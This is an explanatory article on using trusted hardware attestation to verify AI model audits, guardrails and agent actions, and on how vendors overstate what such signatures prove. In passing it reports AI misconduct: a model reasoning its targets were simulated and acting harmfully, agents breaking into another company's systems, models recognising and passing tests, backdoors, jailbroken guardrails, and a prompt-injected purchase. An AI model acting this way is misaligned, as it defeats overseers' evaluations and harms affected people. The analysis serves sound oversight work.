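`(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05, so p is at most about 3/n`

An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests and sees no harm can say, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harm is below about 0.3%. If ten evaluators each do this, matching hashes show that they tested the same model, so they can pool their results and lower the limit to about 0.03%.

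The formula assumes that test requests are like real ones and that the model can't tell them apart. A model that recognizes tests can pass them all. Pooling also doesn't help detect a backdoor if no tester can find its trigger. Even if only 0.03% of answers are harmful, a service that handles a million requests a day could give 300 harmful answers in that time.

Evidence of a fault transfers more easily than evidence of safety, because one well-documented failure shows what a model can do. For example, Järviniemi et al. and Anthropic studied different incidents involving Mythos 5, and both found that the model's reasoning was biased toward treating its targets as simulated. Mythos 5 also had the highest rate of harmful conduct in both recreations, though the rates differed. A company running those weights has reason to worry whatever its own tests found. If its server attests to the weights,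 customers can learn that it runs Mythos 5 and refuse to connect.

A fixed identity also lets people test the same model again when they have better questions. After the incidents, researchers could restart the same model at the moment before an attack and change one piece of evidence at a time. Their results are only as reliable as their assurance that the model is the same one. Outsiders currently rely on the name "Mythos 5" and Anthropic's word for this assurance. A published hash would be stronger evidence.

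Much of this evidence is far weaker once the developer releases a new model, and even two versions of one model can differ in ways that tests barely detect. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on early versions of tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, such as giving up when a task is impossible. The other wasn't, and employees found it much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misconduct. The two versions would have had unrelated hashes, so a verifier could have told them apart instantly, but nobody knew at the time which one to prefer.

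## Attested evaluations and attested guardrails

An attested evaluation is a test of a model run inside a TEE, which signs the result together with hashes of the model and the test. A verifier can tell two versions of a model apart by their hashes, but needs the test results to choose between them. A guardrail is a separate program or model that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. When a guardrail is attested, the TEE signs evidence that that guardrail checked a particular answer.

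Both methods revive property-based attestation, an idea from 2004, and are meant to support the fourth premise, that somebody knows how the measured system behaves. In Private Processing, for example, an attested evaluation would let an auditor test one of Meta's logged models without seeing its weights, and anyone could check that the hash in the result matches the one in the log.

### The three protocols in Attestable Audits

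*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for people who don't trust each other. The developer won't share the model's weights, the auditor will share the test questions only with a regulator, and neither trusts the machine's owner. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test beforehand.

Each protocol begins with a TEE that starts from a published image, creates a key pair and issues an attestation covering the image and the public key. The participants check this attestation, then encrypt their uploads so that only the TEE can read them. The protocols then continue as follows:

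1. Prepare, which is optional: the developer uploads the full model, M. The TEE makes a quantized copy, Mq, which needs less memory. It signs the hashes of both and returns the copy in encrypted form.
2. Audit: the developer uploads Mq, and the auditor uploads the test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed-off compartment that stops either side's code from tampering with the measurements. It then publishes a single overall result, R, with an attestation.
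3. Inference: a TEE that will serve users downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. It shuts down if the developer loads a model with the wrong hash. With every answer, the user receives a signature that ties the answer to the model and to R.

| Protocol | What the signature covers | What the verifier has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Hashes of M and Mq | The copy behaves like the original |
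| Audit | Hashes of Mq and the test, and the result R | The test is a good measure of the behavior that matters |
| Inference | Hash of the model, the prompt, the answer and R | The server uses the model in the same way as the test did |

The audit row follows the paper's description, but in the paper's pseudocode the signature covers only the two hashes, and the TEE publishes the result R separately. In a system built exactly this way, the signature would prove that the test ran but would verify alongside any result, so an attacker could replace a bad score with a good one. The omission is probably a mistake, since the same pseudocode also derives the auditor's decryption key from the developer's upload, which wouldn't work. Ordinary use wouldn't reveal the omission, though, because honest runs would verify normally.

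The last assumption in the table can easily fail. In the prototype's toxicity test, the system prompt contained only an instruction to be helpful and respond to the user's message. A company could serve the same weights with a more permissive prompt, so a verifier also has to compare the serving program and its instructions with those used in the audit.

Schnabl and colleagues make a good case for signing individual answers. A user who receives a harmful answer from an audited model can show a regulator the signed record, which proves that the model produced the answer and that the audit missed the problem. After a self-driving car crashes, a similar record could settle a dispute by showing whether the car was running the model that passed its audit. Signing also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version or mixing up two sets of results.

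### What the audit prototype cost

The prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, to test Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The enclave had no GPU and limited memory, so Schnabl and colleagues stored the weights at 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions; XSum, which tests summarization; and ToxicChat, which has messages to a chatbot, some of them jailbreak attempts. For comparison, they repeated the tests on ordinary processors without an enclave and on a GPU at 16 bits.

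| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Correct on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The paper's conclusion gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure matches the cost of running on four cores without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). Running in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with TEE support to reduce the overhead to about five times.

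They noted that such GPUs could not yet work together on one model, which limited the size of the models an auditor could test. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have since removed this limit by encrypting the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

The accuracy figures depend heavily on the details of the test. The enclave's score is 51.4% if answers the grading program couldn't read count as wrong, and 57.4% if they are left out. Schnabl and colleagues quote a published score of 66.7% for Llama, from a version of the test that shows the model five worked examples first. A TEE could sign any of these numbers as the model's MMLU accuracy and the claim would be true, so a customer comparing two signed scores also has to check that the test hashes match.

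### What 12 toxic answers in 500 can show

The enclave's 2.4% toxicity rate comes from 12 toxic answers in 500. The signature can prove this count, but a user wants to know the rate across all the messages people might send, and these 500 are only a sample. Wilson's formula, which works well for small percentages, gives a range for the underlying rate. With p for the measured rate, n for the number of prompts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

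`range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)`

For p = 0.024 and n = 500, the range is 1.4% to 4.1%. The GPU's 13 toxic answers give a range of 1.5% to 4.4%, so the test doesn't show which version is more toxic. An auditor would need about 96,000 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true rates of 2.4% and 2.6%. At a hypothetical 100 tokens per answer, that would take the enclave two months and the GPU 13 hours. If attested evaluations ran faster, auditors could run larger tests and detect smaller differences.

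The range accounts only for luck in the choice of prompts. It also matters how the auditor decides that an answer is toxic. Schnabl and colleagues used a small language model, DistilBERT, as the judge. Any such judge misses some toxic answers and wrongly flags some harmless ones:

`measured rate = share of toxic answers caught × true rate`
`+ share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true rate)`

Suppose the judge catches 60% of toxic answers. If it never flags a harmless one, a measured toxicity rate of 2.4% means the true rate is 4%. If it flags 2% of harmless answers, the true rate is about 0.7%. The signature is valid in both cases. A model that detects the test and behaves better during it would also get a valid signature on a misleading score.

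### An audit of a copy

The prepare protocol lets a developer audit a quantized copy of a model and deploy the full model. Schnabl and colleagues say the developer can convince others that the audit of the copy is "a valid approximation". The signature proves that the TEE made the copy from the full model, but showing that the two behave alike requires separate evidence.

The prototype provides only weak evidence of this. In a separate comparison, Schnabl and colleagues found 10 toxic answers in 500 at 2 bits, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits, and suggested that quantization might have a minimal effect on toxicity. But with 500 prompts per version, they had only about an even chance of detecting a doubling from 2.4% to 4.8%. On MMLU, the copy scored 7.5 points below the GPU version, with a 95% range of about 1 to 14 points, so the copy was probably worse. The two versions also had different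 context lengths, which may explain part of the gap.

In Kadadekar's larger study, Q4_K_M, the 4-bit format in Schnabl and colleagues' comparison, barely changed refusal rates, while some other formats changed them more. An audit of a Q4_K_M copy might therefore be a reasonable guide to the full model's refusals, but the prepare signature does not show this. The inference protocol allows the audited copy itself to be deployed, which avoids the problem.

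### Signing a model's training and test scores

Audit results are only one kind of property that a TEE can sign. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, started from model cards, the short documents in which developers describe how they trained a model and how well it performs. Readers usually have to trust the developer. Laminator runs a short Python program in an Intel SGX enclave to measure a property and sign the result. It can attest to:

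- the makeup of the training data, such as the ratio of men to women
- the fact that a given training run on given data produced the model
- the model's accuracy, its fairness, and its robustness to inputs that someone has altered to fool it
- the fact that a given model produced a given output from a given input

For fairness, the example property compares how often the model gives a negative decision to two groups:

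`gap = | P(negative decision | group 0) − P(negative decision | group 1) |`

A TEE can calculate a fairness metric exactly and sign the result, but there are several definitions of fairness, and a lender could choose the one on which its model does best. Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". Their example is training with differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model reveals about any individual. Attestation can show that the training program ran, but a bug in the program could leave individuals exposed. Laminator therefore relies on outside bodies to certify that datasets are suitable and that each enclave program measures the property it is supposed to measure.

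Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on small classifiers with at most 15 million parameters. Measuring and signing took at most about 2% extra time, except for single predictions. The smallest model made a prediction in under a millisecond, but a hardware signature took 29 milliseconds, so a signed prediction took about 40 times as long as an unsigned one. When the hardware instead attested to a key once and software used that key to sign each prediction, the extra time for that model fell from 29.7 to 0.9 milliseconds.

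*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to language models, using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The system can also attest to fine-tuning, quantization and whole chat sessions. For an evaluation, the signature covers hashes of the model, its tokenizer, the test data and the score, and it includes the GPU's own attestation. Schnabl and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't explicitly list the score. *PAL*M*'s list omits system prompts and sampling settings, so a verifier can know them only if they are in the measured program or the test data.

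Language models also need more training data than fits in protected memory. If the TEE hashed a dataset on an outside disk and then trained on it, the disk's owner could change records in between. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore have the TEE hash each record as it reads it. Training programs read records in random order, so a register that is sensitive to order, like the one in a measured boot, would give a different value each time. Instead, the system multiplies the hashes together:

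`dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × ... × h(record n, n) mod q`

Here q is a large prime, and "mod" means the remainder after division. With toy hashes of 4, 7 and 5 and q = 11, the product is 140 and the remainder is 8, whatever order the hashes are multiplied in. If someone changes the second record and its hash becomes 6, the product is 120 and the remainder is 10. Each hash includes the record's position, so an attacker can't swap records without changing the result.

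The following times are for operations with the dataset on disk, where the operation uses one:

| Operation | Without attestation | With attestation | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 774 seconds | 813 seconds | 5% |
| Running MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
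| A 50-question session with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| A single inference with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |
| Preprocessing part of a book collection | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages, such as 66% for the single inference and about 11% for the MMLU test, because they divide the extra time by the new total instead of the original time. By either measure, attesting to an evaluation is now practical. Hashing the 15-gigabyte model accounts for nearly all of the extra time in the single inference, so a server that hashes its model once and then answers many questions spends much less extra time on each.

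### What the formal proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that looks for attacks by considering every way an attacker could intercept, combine and replay messages. They modeled four versions, with the dataset in memory or on disk and the output public or private. Tamarin confirmed that the signing keys stay secret, that any evidence the verifier accepts came from the expected signer, and that the measured program was installed beforehand. It also confirmed that for any operation op, input I and output O:

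`verifier accepts (op, I, O) → O = runOp(op, I)`

This prevents anyone from replacing a test score with an invented one. But runOp stands for any operation, and the proof would be the same for a grading program that labeled every answer safe. Someone still has to read the grading program and judge the questions.

The proof also assumes that the GPU and the confidential virtual machine form a single trusted unit, and that an outside authority supplies the expected hashes. For datasets on disk, the researchers proved one step by hand. They exclude attacks by people with physical access to the machine. This exclusion matters more for an evaluation than for some other uses of TEEs, because the company whose model is being evaluated may own the machine and has an obvious motive to raise the model's score.

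### Secret test questions and selective publication

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reports an evaluation of a commercial model in which each side kept its material secret from the other. The group, from Google and several other organizations, used an H100 GPU in Google's cloud to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. With Singapore's AI Safety Institute, they also tested how readily the model produced harmful content specific to Singapore. A 2024 pilot by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of test data.

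Test scores are more meaningful when the questions are kept secret. If a developer sees the questions, the questions may end up in the training data, even by accident, and the next model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. An evaluator who sends questions through a developer's ordinary interface reveals them to the developer, and developers rarely hand over the weights an evaluator would need to run the model privately.

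Both sides check the enclave's attestation before uploading anything, and the enclave runs only code that both have approved. Either side can hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This protects the questions better than the score, because an evaluator who can't read all the code that runs the model can't be sure what that code does to the answers.

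Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantees. In the pilot, however, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. The evaluators relied on hardware in Google's custody to keep their questions from Google, much as WhatsApp's users rely on hardware to keep their messages from Meta. The pilot's software was easier to check than Meta's because anyone can rebuild every layer above the closed firmware from public source code and compare the hashes.

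To rely on the score, Gemini's ordinary customers would still need evidence that Google's servers run the same weights in the same way.

Even if the test is secret and the machine runs it correctly, a developer can choose which results to publish. Schnabl and colleagues tested the same 4-bit weights three times on processors and found toxicity rates of 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7%. They attribute the differences to randomness in how the model picks words. A developer who ran an audit three times could publish only the lowest figure, and its signature would be genuine. Trask and colleagues cite a leading lab that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best score. An attested score would let customers check that they were getting the winning variant, but they wouldn't learn about the other 26.

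Chantasantitam and colleagues discuss this problem for individual answers. They suggest that verifiers either publish nonces that expire, which limits how long a provider can keep trying for a better answer, or ask for evidence covering a whole chat session. For evaluations, the TEE could log hashes of the model and the test before the test begins. A developer could still stop the machine when a test went badly, but the log would then show an audit with no result.

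### Proof that a guardrail ran

An audit describes a particular model, so the developer has to repeat it after every change. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for proving that a known guardrail checks what an AI agent produces, while leaving the developer free to change the agent. The method is meant for agents that strangers run on public platforms. Users can't see whether such an agent has the safety checks its developer advertises, and an honest developer may not want to publish the agent's prompts.

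An open-source program in the TEE contains the guardrail and controls everything that goes into and out of the agent. The TEE measures this program at startup, and the developer then loads the private agent into it. After each response, the TEE signs the program's measurement together with:

`d = Hash(x, r)`

Here x is the user's message and r is the response. The user computes the expected measurement from the source code, recomputes d from the conversation, and checks Amazon's signature. If both values match and the signature is valid, the guardrail program handled this message and produced this response.

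Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and send messages on its owner's behalf. They then simulated three kinds of tampering:

| What they changed | What the verifier noticed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | Wrong measurement | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the attestation | Invalid signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Wrong value of d | 100 of 100 |

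The cryptography should guarantee these results, so they mainly show that the implementation works. They don't cover a developer who leaves the code unchanged and looks for harmful answers that pass the guardrail.

Jin and colleagues report that latency rose by 34% on average, and by 25% to 38% for individual steps. Creating an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took 5, delays that chatbot users would hardly notice. Because the enclave has to keep the whole system in memory, it needed a server that cost 18.5 times as much as the small one that would otherwise be enough, though still only 19 cents an hour.

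The guardrail for unsafe content was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On ToxicChat it caught 54% of the unsafe content (its recall), and 59% of its warnings were correct (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

`F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56`

If an agent gives unsafe answers to 1% of requests and the guardrail catches 54% of those answers, users will still see unsafe answers to 0.46% of requests, each with a valid proof. The proof shows that the rate isn't the full 1%, which is useful if users suspect the developer of skipping the guardrail, but lowering the rate further requires a better guardrail.

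The rate could be much higher with a dishonest developer. The guardrail has to be open source for users to verify it, so the developer can practice against it and find wording that gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that jailbreaks its guardrail and then presents misleading advice with a valid proof. They state that the method does not prove safety. To reduce the risk, they recommend that users demand the guardrails that researchers consider best, since few users can judge a guardrail themselves.

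The prototype's attestation also doesn't identify the agent, because the developer loads the agent after the TEE has taken its measurement. This keeps the agent private, but if a bug in the surrounding program let the agent run commands in the enclave, the agent could bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only prompts, not executable code.

No language model runs inside the enclave. The agent uses GPT-5.1 through an outside interface, and the guardrail program reaches Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model providers. The attestation can show that the program sent a message for checking and acted on the reply, but not which model replied. OpenRouter or the provider could therefore substitute a different model, which attestation is supposed to prevent. The program can verify that it has reached the genuine OpenRouter, but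 users still have to trust OpenRouter and the provider behind it.

In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the signed data also left out the user's message. A user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advised against it and attached an attestation. Because the signature covered only the response, a developer could get a signed "Yes, that's a safe choice" to a harmless question and present it as the answer to a dangerous one. Including the user's message, x, in the hash, as the main design does, prevents this. The agent also wrote "tee_verified: true" under its answer, but any chatbot could write that. Only the attached attestation document is evidence, and the user has to check it independently.

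### Checking an agent's actions

A guardrail can run inside the TEE if it is small enough. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, a monitor in the TEE checks the model's output before release, and the system rewrites passages that would reveal another person's private data. Users don't have to rely on an outside service, but they still have to trust the monitor to recognize private information the model has paraphrased.

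For agents, an unauthorized action may be more harmful than a bad answer, and it is often easier to define. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a test environment where regulators could examine agents before release without seeing the model's weights. For each user request, the system writes a policy that lists the applicable regulations, the tools the agent should call and in what order, the operating system functions it may use, and when it must stop. A monitor checks each action against this policy and blocks violations. The TEE attests to the policy, the monitor's decisions and a record of the agent's actions, which adds less than 1% to the running time.

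Suppose a user asks an agent to collect product reviews, summarize them and email the summary. A malicious review contains an instruction to make a purchase. The purchase isn't in the policy, so the monitor blocks it, and regulators can verify the block from the signed record. The monitor only has to compare the requested tool with a list, so it doesn't need to interpret the review.

Checking compliance with regulations is much less certain. The system describes an action by its sender, its recipient, the type of information sent, the person it concerns and the conditions of sending. It then uses a fixed language model to judge whether the action complies with GDPR, the European privacy law, or HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. The signature can prove that this model approved the action, but the model may have misinterpreted the law. The list of permitted tools can also be wrong, because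 another language model plans the expected sequence of calls. If that plan includes an unnecessary purchase, the monitor will allow it and the TEE will sign a record that the agent followed its policy.

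## How safety claims outrun the attestation behind them

An advertisement can easily present a signed record that an agent followed its policy as proof that the agent is safe. Jin and colleagues warned against this when they presented their proof that a guardrail had run. Vendors, industry groups and governance researchers are often less careful. They usually start with a true statement about attestation, then skip one or more of the five premises needed to infer safe behavior from a pass.

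### "Genuine and behaving correctly"

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that develops standards for security chips, writes in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that customers now expect continuous proof that the machines running their sensitive workloads are "genuine and behaving correctly". For a network switch, loading the intended software is nearly the same as behaving correctly, but a server can load the intended software and still run a language model that gives wrong drug doses. The quoted phrase leaves out the fourth premise, that somebody knows how the measured system behaves.

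The phrase is milder in context. The next sentence is about hardware meeting a security policy, and the Trusted Computing Group later explains that a software hash becomes meaningful only once someone ties it to something like an audit. It adds that a transparency log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software. If a government forced a cloud company to install a compromised build, customers would learn nothing useful from an unexplained hash. Readers will get a fair idea of what a pass means from the whole article, but not from the line about customers alone.

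A single word can imply the third premise, that the machine is still running what it measured, without stating it. Bursell (2025) gave the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* as executive director of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The website that hosts the talk summarizes attestation, in its own words rather than Bursell's, as proof that models, data and computations "remain secure and unaltered". Load-time attestation shows that a file was unaltered when the machine loaded it, so the claim in "remain" requires other evidence.

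### Private, trustworthy and compliant

In a response to the UK government about secure AI infrastructure, the Confidential Computing Consortium recommended TEEs, attestation and quantum-resistant encryption. It said that such measures together "establish verifiable trust in AI systems". It was concerned with threats such as model theft and tampering with infrastructure. The measures limit who can read or change a system, but a system that nobody has tampered with can still give bad advice. Anyone who takes "trust in AI systems" to mean trust in the answers has skipped the fourth and fifth premises.

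In *Composite Attestation*, a post from the security company Fortanix, Gururaj (2026) admits that people in security use "trust" loosely. A security architect who asks whether to trust a system is really asking what evidence shows that the environment is what it is claimed to be. The Consortium's statement is reasonable in that narrow sense, but a government official writing AI policy may not know it.

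Claims of compliance are harder to defend. The startup EQTY Lab (2024) launched Verifiable Compute with a promise of "certificates of authenticity and compliance" and AI that is "explainable, accountable, and secure at runtime". The product uses TEEs from Intel and NVIDIA to record the data and code in each AI computation. It checks them against rules, including some from the EU AI Act, and stops the system if a mandatory control is missing.

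A certificate can prove that these checks ran. But the Act also requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and someone has to decide how much accuracy is appropriate before a program can check for it. The claim that a system is "explainable" has even less support, because a record of the files behind an answer doesn't explain why the model gave that answer.

In July 2025, EQTY Lab offered "unprecedented security and safety guarantees". It listed four benefits, none of which concerns harmful answers: meeting data protection rules and other standards, protecting valuable models and data, verifying outputs, and doing all this without losing speed.

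### What a compliance record contains

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a format for signed records of what AI agents do. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute in Abu Dhabi. In the Linux Foundation's (2026) announcement that it was taking over TRACE, an Intel vice president said organizations need "proof that governance policies were enforced". In *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026), OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, concedes that people may not always be able to predict how models reason, but says that with TRACE they can control what agents may do and "prove what they actually did".

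*TRACE v0.1* (2026), a preview of the format, includes an example record for an agent that processes payments. Its main fields give a better idea than the slogans of what TRACE could prove:

| Field | Content in the example | What a verifier still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a hash of its weights | How the model behaves |
| Runtime | A measurement from AMD SEV-SNP | Whether anything changed after startup |
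| Policy | A hash of the rules, with the mode set to "enforce" | Whether the rules forbid the right things |
| Tool transcript | A hash, and a count of three calls | What the calls were, and whether the agent should have made them |
| Appraisal | "Affirming", with the address of the verifier's policy | What that policy requires |

The tool transcript supports Fulkerson's claim about what agents did, provided every action goes through the measured software, because an action that takes another route leaves no entry. The hash of the weights is less convincing. Anthropic doesn't give customers Claude's weights, so a customer's TEE couldn't compute this hash and would have to copy it from somebody else. "Affirming" is also easy to misread in a compliance document. The term comes from the draft standard by Voit and colleagues, which doesn't cover a model's outputs.

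OPAQUE promoted TRACE by citing an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OPAQUE correctly argued that a written policy doesn't prove which controls remained in force, and a signed record would help investigators afterwards. But in the four incidents Anthropic examined, a setup error had left the internet connection open. If a policy file had contained that error, TRACE would have produced valid records of the system enforcing the faulty policy.

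*Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026), a short trade-press article, describes the limits of TRACE's evidence better than the launch publicity did. The evidence can verify that a specified workload ran under recorded conditions, but not that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. According to the project's documentation, TRACE also doesn't protect a TEE against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing, or record a model's chain of thought.

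### Tests and audits with a narrow scope

A company can also overstate what it has passed by not saying what the tests covered. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is a standard for keeping a model's weights encrypted until a customer's machine passes attestation. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's 91 public tests check the protocol's logic using made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. A company could truthfully advertise that it passes all 91 tests without having tested a real chip.

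OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on real AMD, Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Pogorelec notes that even on real hardware, a valid signature doesn't show whether the chip signed with its own key or an attacker signed with a stolen copy.

NCC Group, one of the two companies that audited Private Processing, also reviewed Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review. To its credit, NCC Group (2025) lists near the beginning of its report both the components it examined and those it excluded. The review did not cover the underlying platform, which is based on AMD SEV-SNP, or the phone apps that use the service. Users depend on both, so "NCC Group audited Private AI Compute" is true but misleading if the exclusions are left out.

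### Two meanings of "attestation"

Some overstatements come from confusing two meanings of "attestation." In auditing and corporate governance, an attestation is a statement that a person or organization signs, such as "I have reviewed this model and it meets our fairness policy." The signer can attest to anything they can judge, including whether a use of the model is acceptable. They can also be careless or dishonest, and a court or employer can hold them responsible. In hardware attestation, a chip signs the statement, and it can attest only to what it can measure or compute. Pressure from a client won't lead it to sign a false measurement, but it can't judge whether the model is fair.

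*Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a reference page from the American research organization RAND, mixes the two meanings of attestation. It defines attestation as assurance about a system's characteristics, such as an AI model's "performance, fairness, robustness, and transparency". It then cites ModelOp, a company that sells governance software, on how organizations use attestations to document approved uses and support annual reviews. Its product list includes AMD's and Intel's TEEs alongside software for managing AI governance.

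RAND's definition has some basis, since the page also cites work by Schnabl and colleagues and by Duddu and colleagues in which a TEE runs a test and signs the score. But someone who buys an AMD SEV server because of this page will get measurements of code, not assurances of fairness. The page also repeats, with attribution, a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues' physical attack on Intel TDX shows that this isn't true of every enclave.

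The Confidential Computing Consortium has complained about the same ambiguity. In 2023 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design, published a statement on the risks of attestation on the open internet. The consortium (2023) asked for changes to the statement, objecting first to the title's "unqualified use of the term attestation". It worried that readers would turn against useful technologies that share the name. Unqualified praise is also a problem because it leads people to expect too much of these technologies.

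The two kinds of attestation can work together if everyone keeps track of who is vouching for what. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that several independent authorities each confirm one precondition before an AI agent takes an important action, and that no single confirmation is enough. The proposal is modeled on institutions such as licensing bodies, records systems and testing services. Before a hospital's agent orders a drug, for example, a chip could attest to the software, a testing service to the error rate, and a doctor to the patient's need for the drug. The doctor would still have to sign off even if the chip had already done so, and each confirmation would have to be current.

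### A paper that stays within its evidence

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a design guide for running models in TEEs. It defines an attestation document as proof that a TEE is running the expected code. The guide covers how to keep users' data and the model's weights confidential, but only while the model is answering. It warns, for example, that insecure backups of the weights could make these protections pointless.

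A measurement of the server program may reveal little about the model. In their guide, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that decrypts and loads whatever weights the owner supplies, so that the same program can serve many models. Two servers with identical launch measurements could therefore run different models, and only a separate hash of the weights would distinguish them.

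The guide is just as specific about who can be sure of what. If users can't inspect the program that handles their data, the data may still be confidential, but they are taking the model owner's word for it. The guide also calls for assurance that the compiled program matches its source code, which can come from a reproducible build, an analysis comparing the two, or a third party that has already checked the program. This detail takes more words than "secure" or "trusted", but it shows customers which claims they could check themselves.

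### What governance proposals expect

Researchers who want to verify compliance with AI rules instead need attestation to convince a regulator or a rival country, which may have good reason to suspect the machine's owner.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, a tool for verifying how a developer trained a model. AICert is a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, and the startup Mithril Security. It uses a security chip to measure the machine's software, then ties hashes of the training program and data to the finished weights. Nobody can check a model's origin by repeating the training, because training is partly random and usually produces different weights each time.

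Aguirre and Millet write that, with such a record, a verifier can attest that the fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors". This doesn't follow, because if somebody poisoned the training data beforehand, the hash of the poisoned data will still match. Near the end of the article, they acknowledge that the project does not yet address detecting poisoned models and data, works only for fine-tuning, needs publicly available data, and has had no outside audit. RAND advises against using AICert in production, noting that it was still under development in August 2025.

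The record would still help if someone later found a backdoor, because investigators would know which data to search and the developer couldn't deny having used that data.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, is more careful about what attestation contributes. The essay came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international treaty to restrict AI development, but it doesn't represent the institute's position. The essay describes a system in which companies would declare what their servers do, much as countries declare nuclear material. Inspectors would have to verify that the declarations are accurate and complete, and that the work followed the rules.

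Attestation helps with accuracy. It also helps with the rules if measured software enforces them and someone has reviewed that software. It doesn't reveal omissions, because a hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine with no monitoring while the first one keeps passing. A rough calculation in the essay shows how much this matters. If a data center with 10,000 GPUs hides 1% of its capacity, and each GPU performs 10^15 operations per second:

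`0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 hidden operations per second`
`10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days`

MIRI's proposed treaty sets its strict threshold at 10^24 operations. A company could reach that threshold in about four months while every declared server passed attestation.

To catch hidden work, Gloria Z suggests monitoring power and network traffic, repeating randomly chosen computations, and giving servers surprise tasks that they can finish in time only if the declared model is already in the GPU's memory. There is no settled design yet for this or for preventing forged reports. Anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce valid reports without owning the chip, and a government might pressure a chip maker in its own country to do so. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* avoids depending on chip makers by using repeated computation, cross-checks and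 physical monitoring, so that the two sides don't need to trust any digital component in common.

Gloria Z is nevertheless optimistic. Companies already build TEE services because customers want privacy, and inspectors could reuse them. Measured software could apply safety filters and age limits to every conversation without letting the company or a government read them. This is a good argument for using attestation to enforce safety rules, even if attestation can't show that the rules are adequate.

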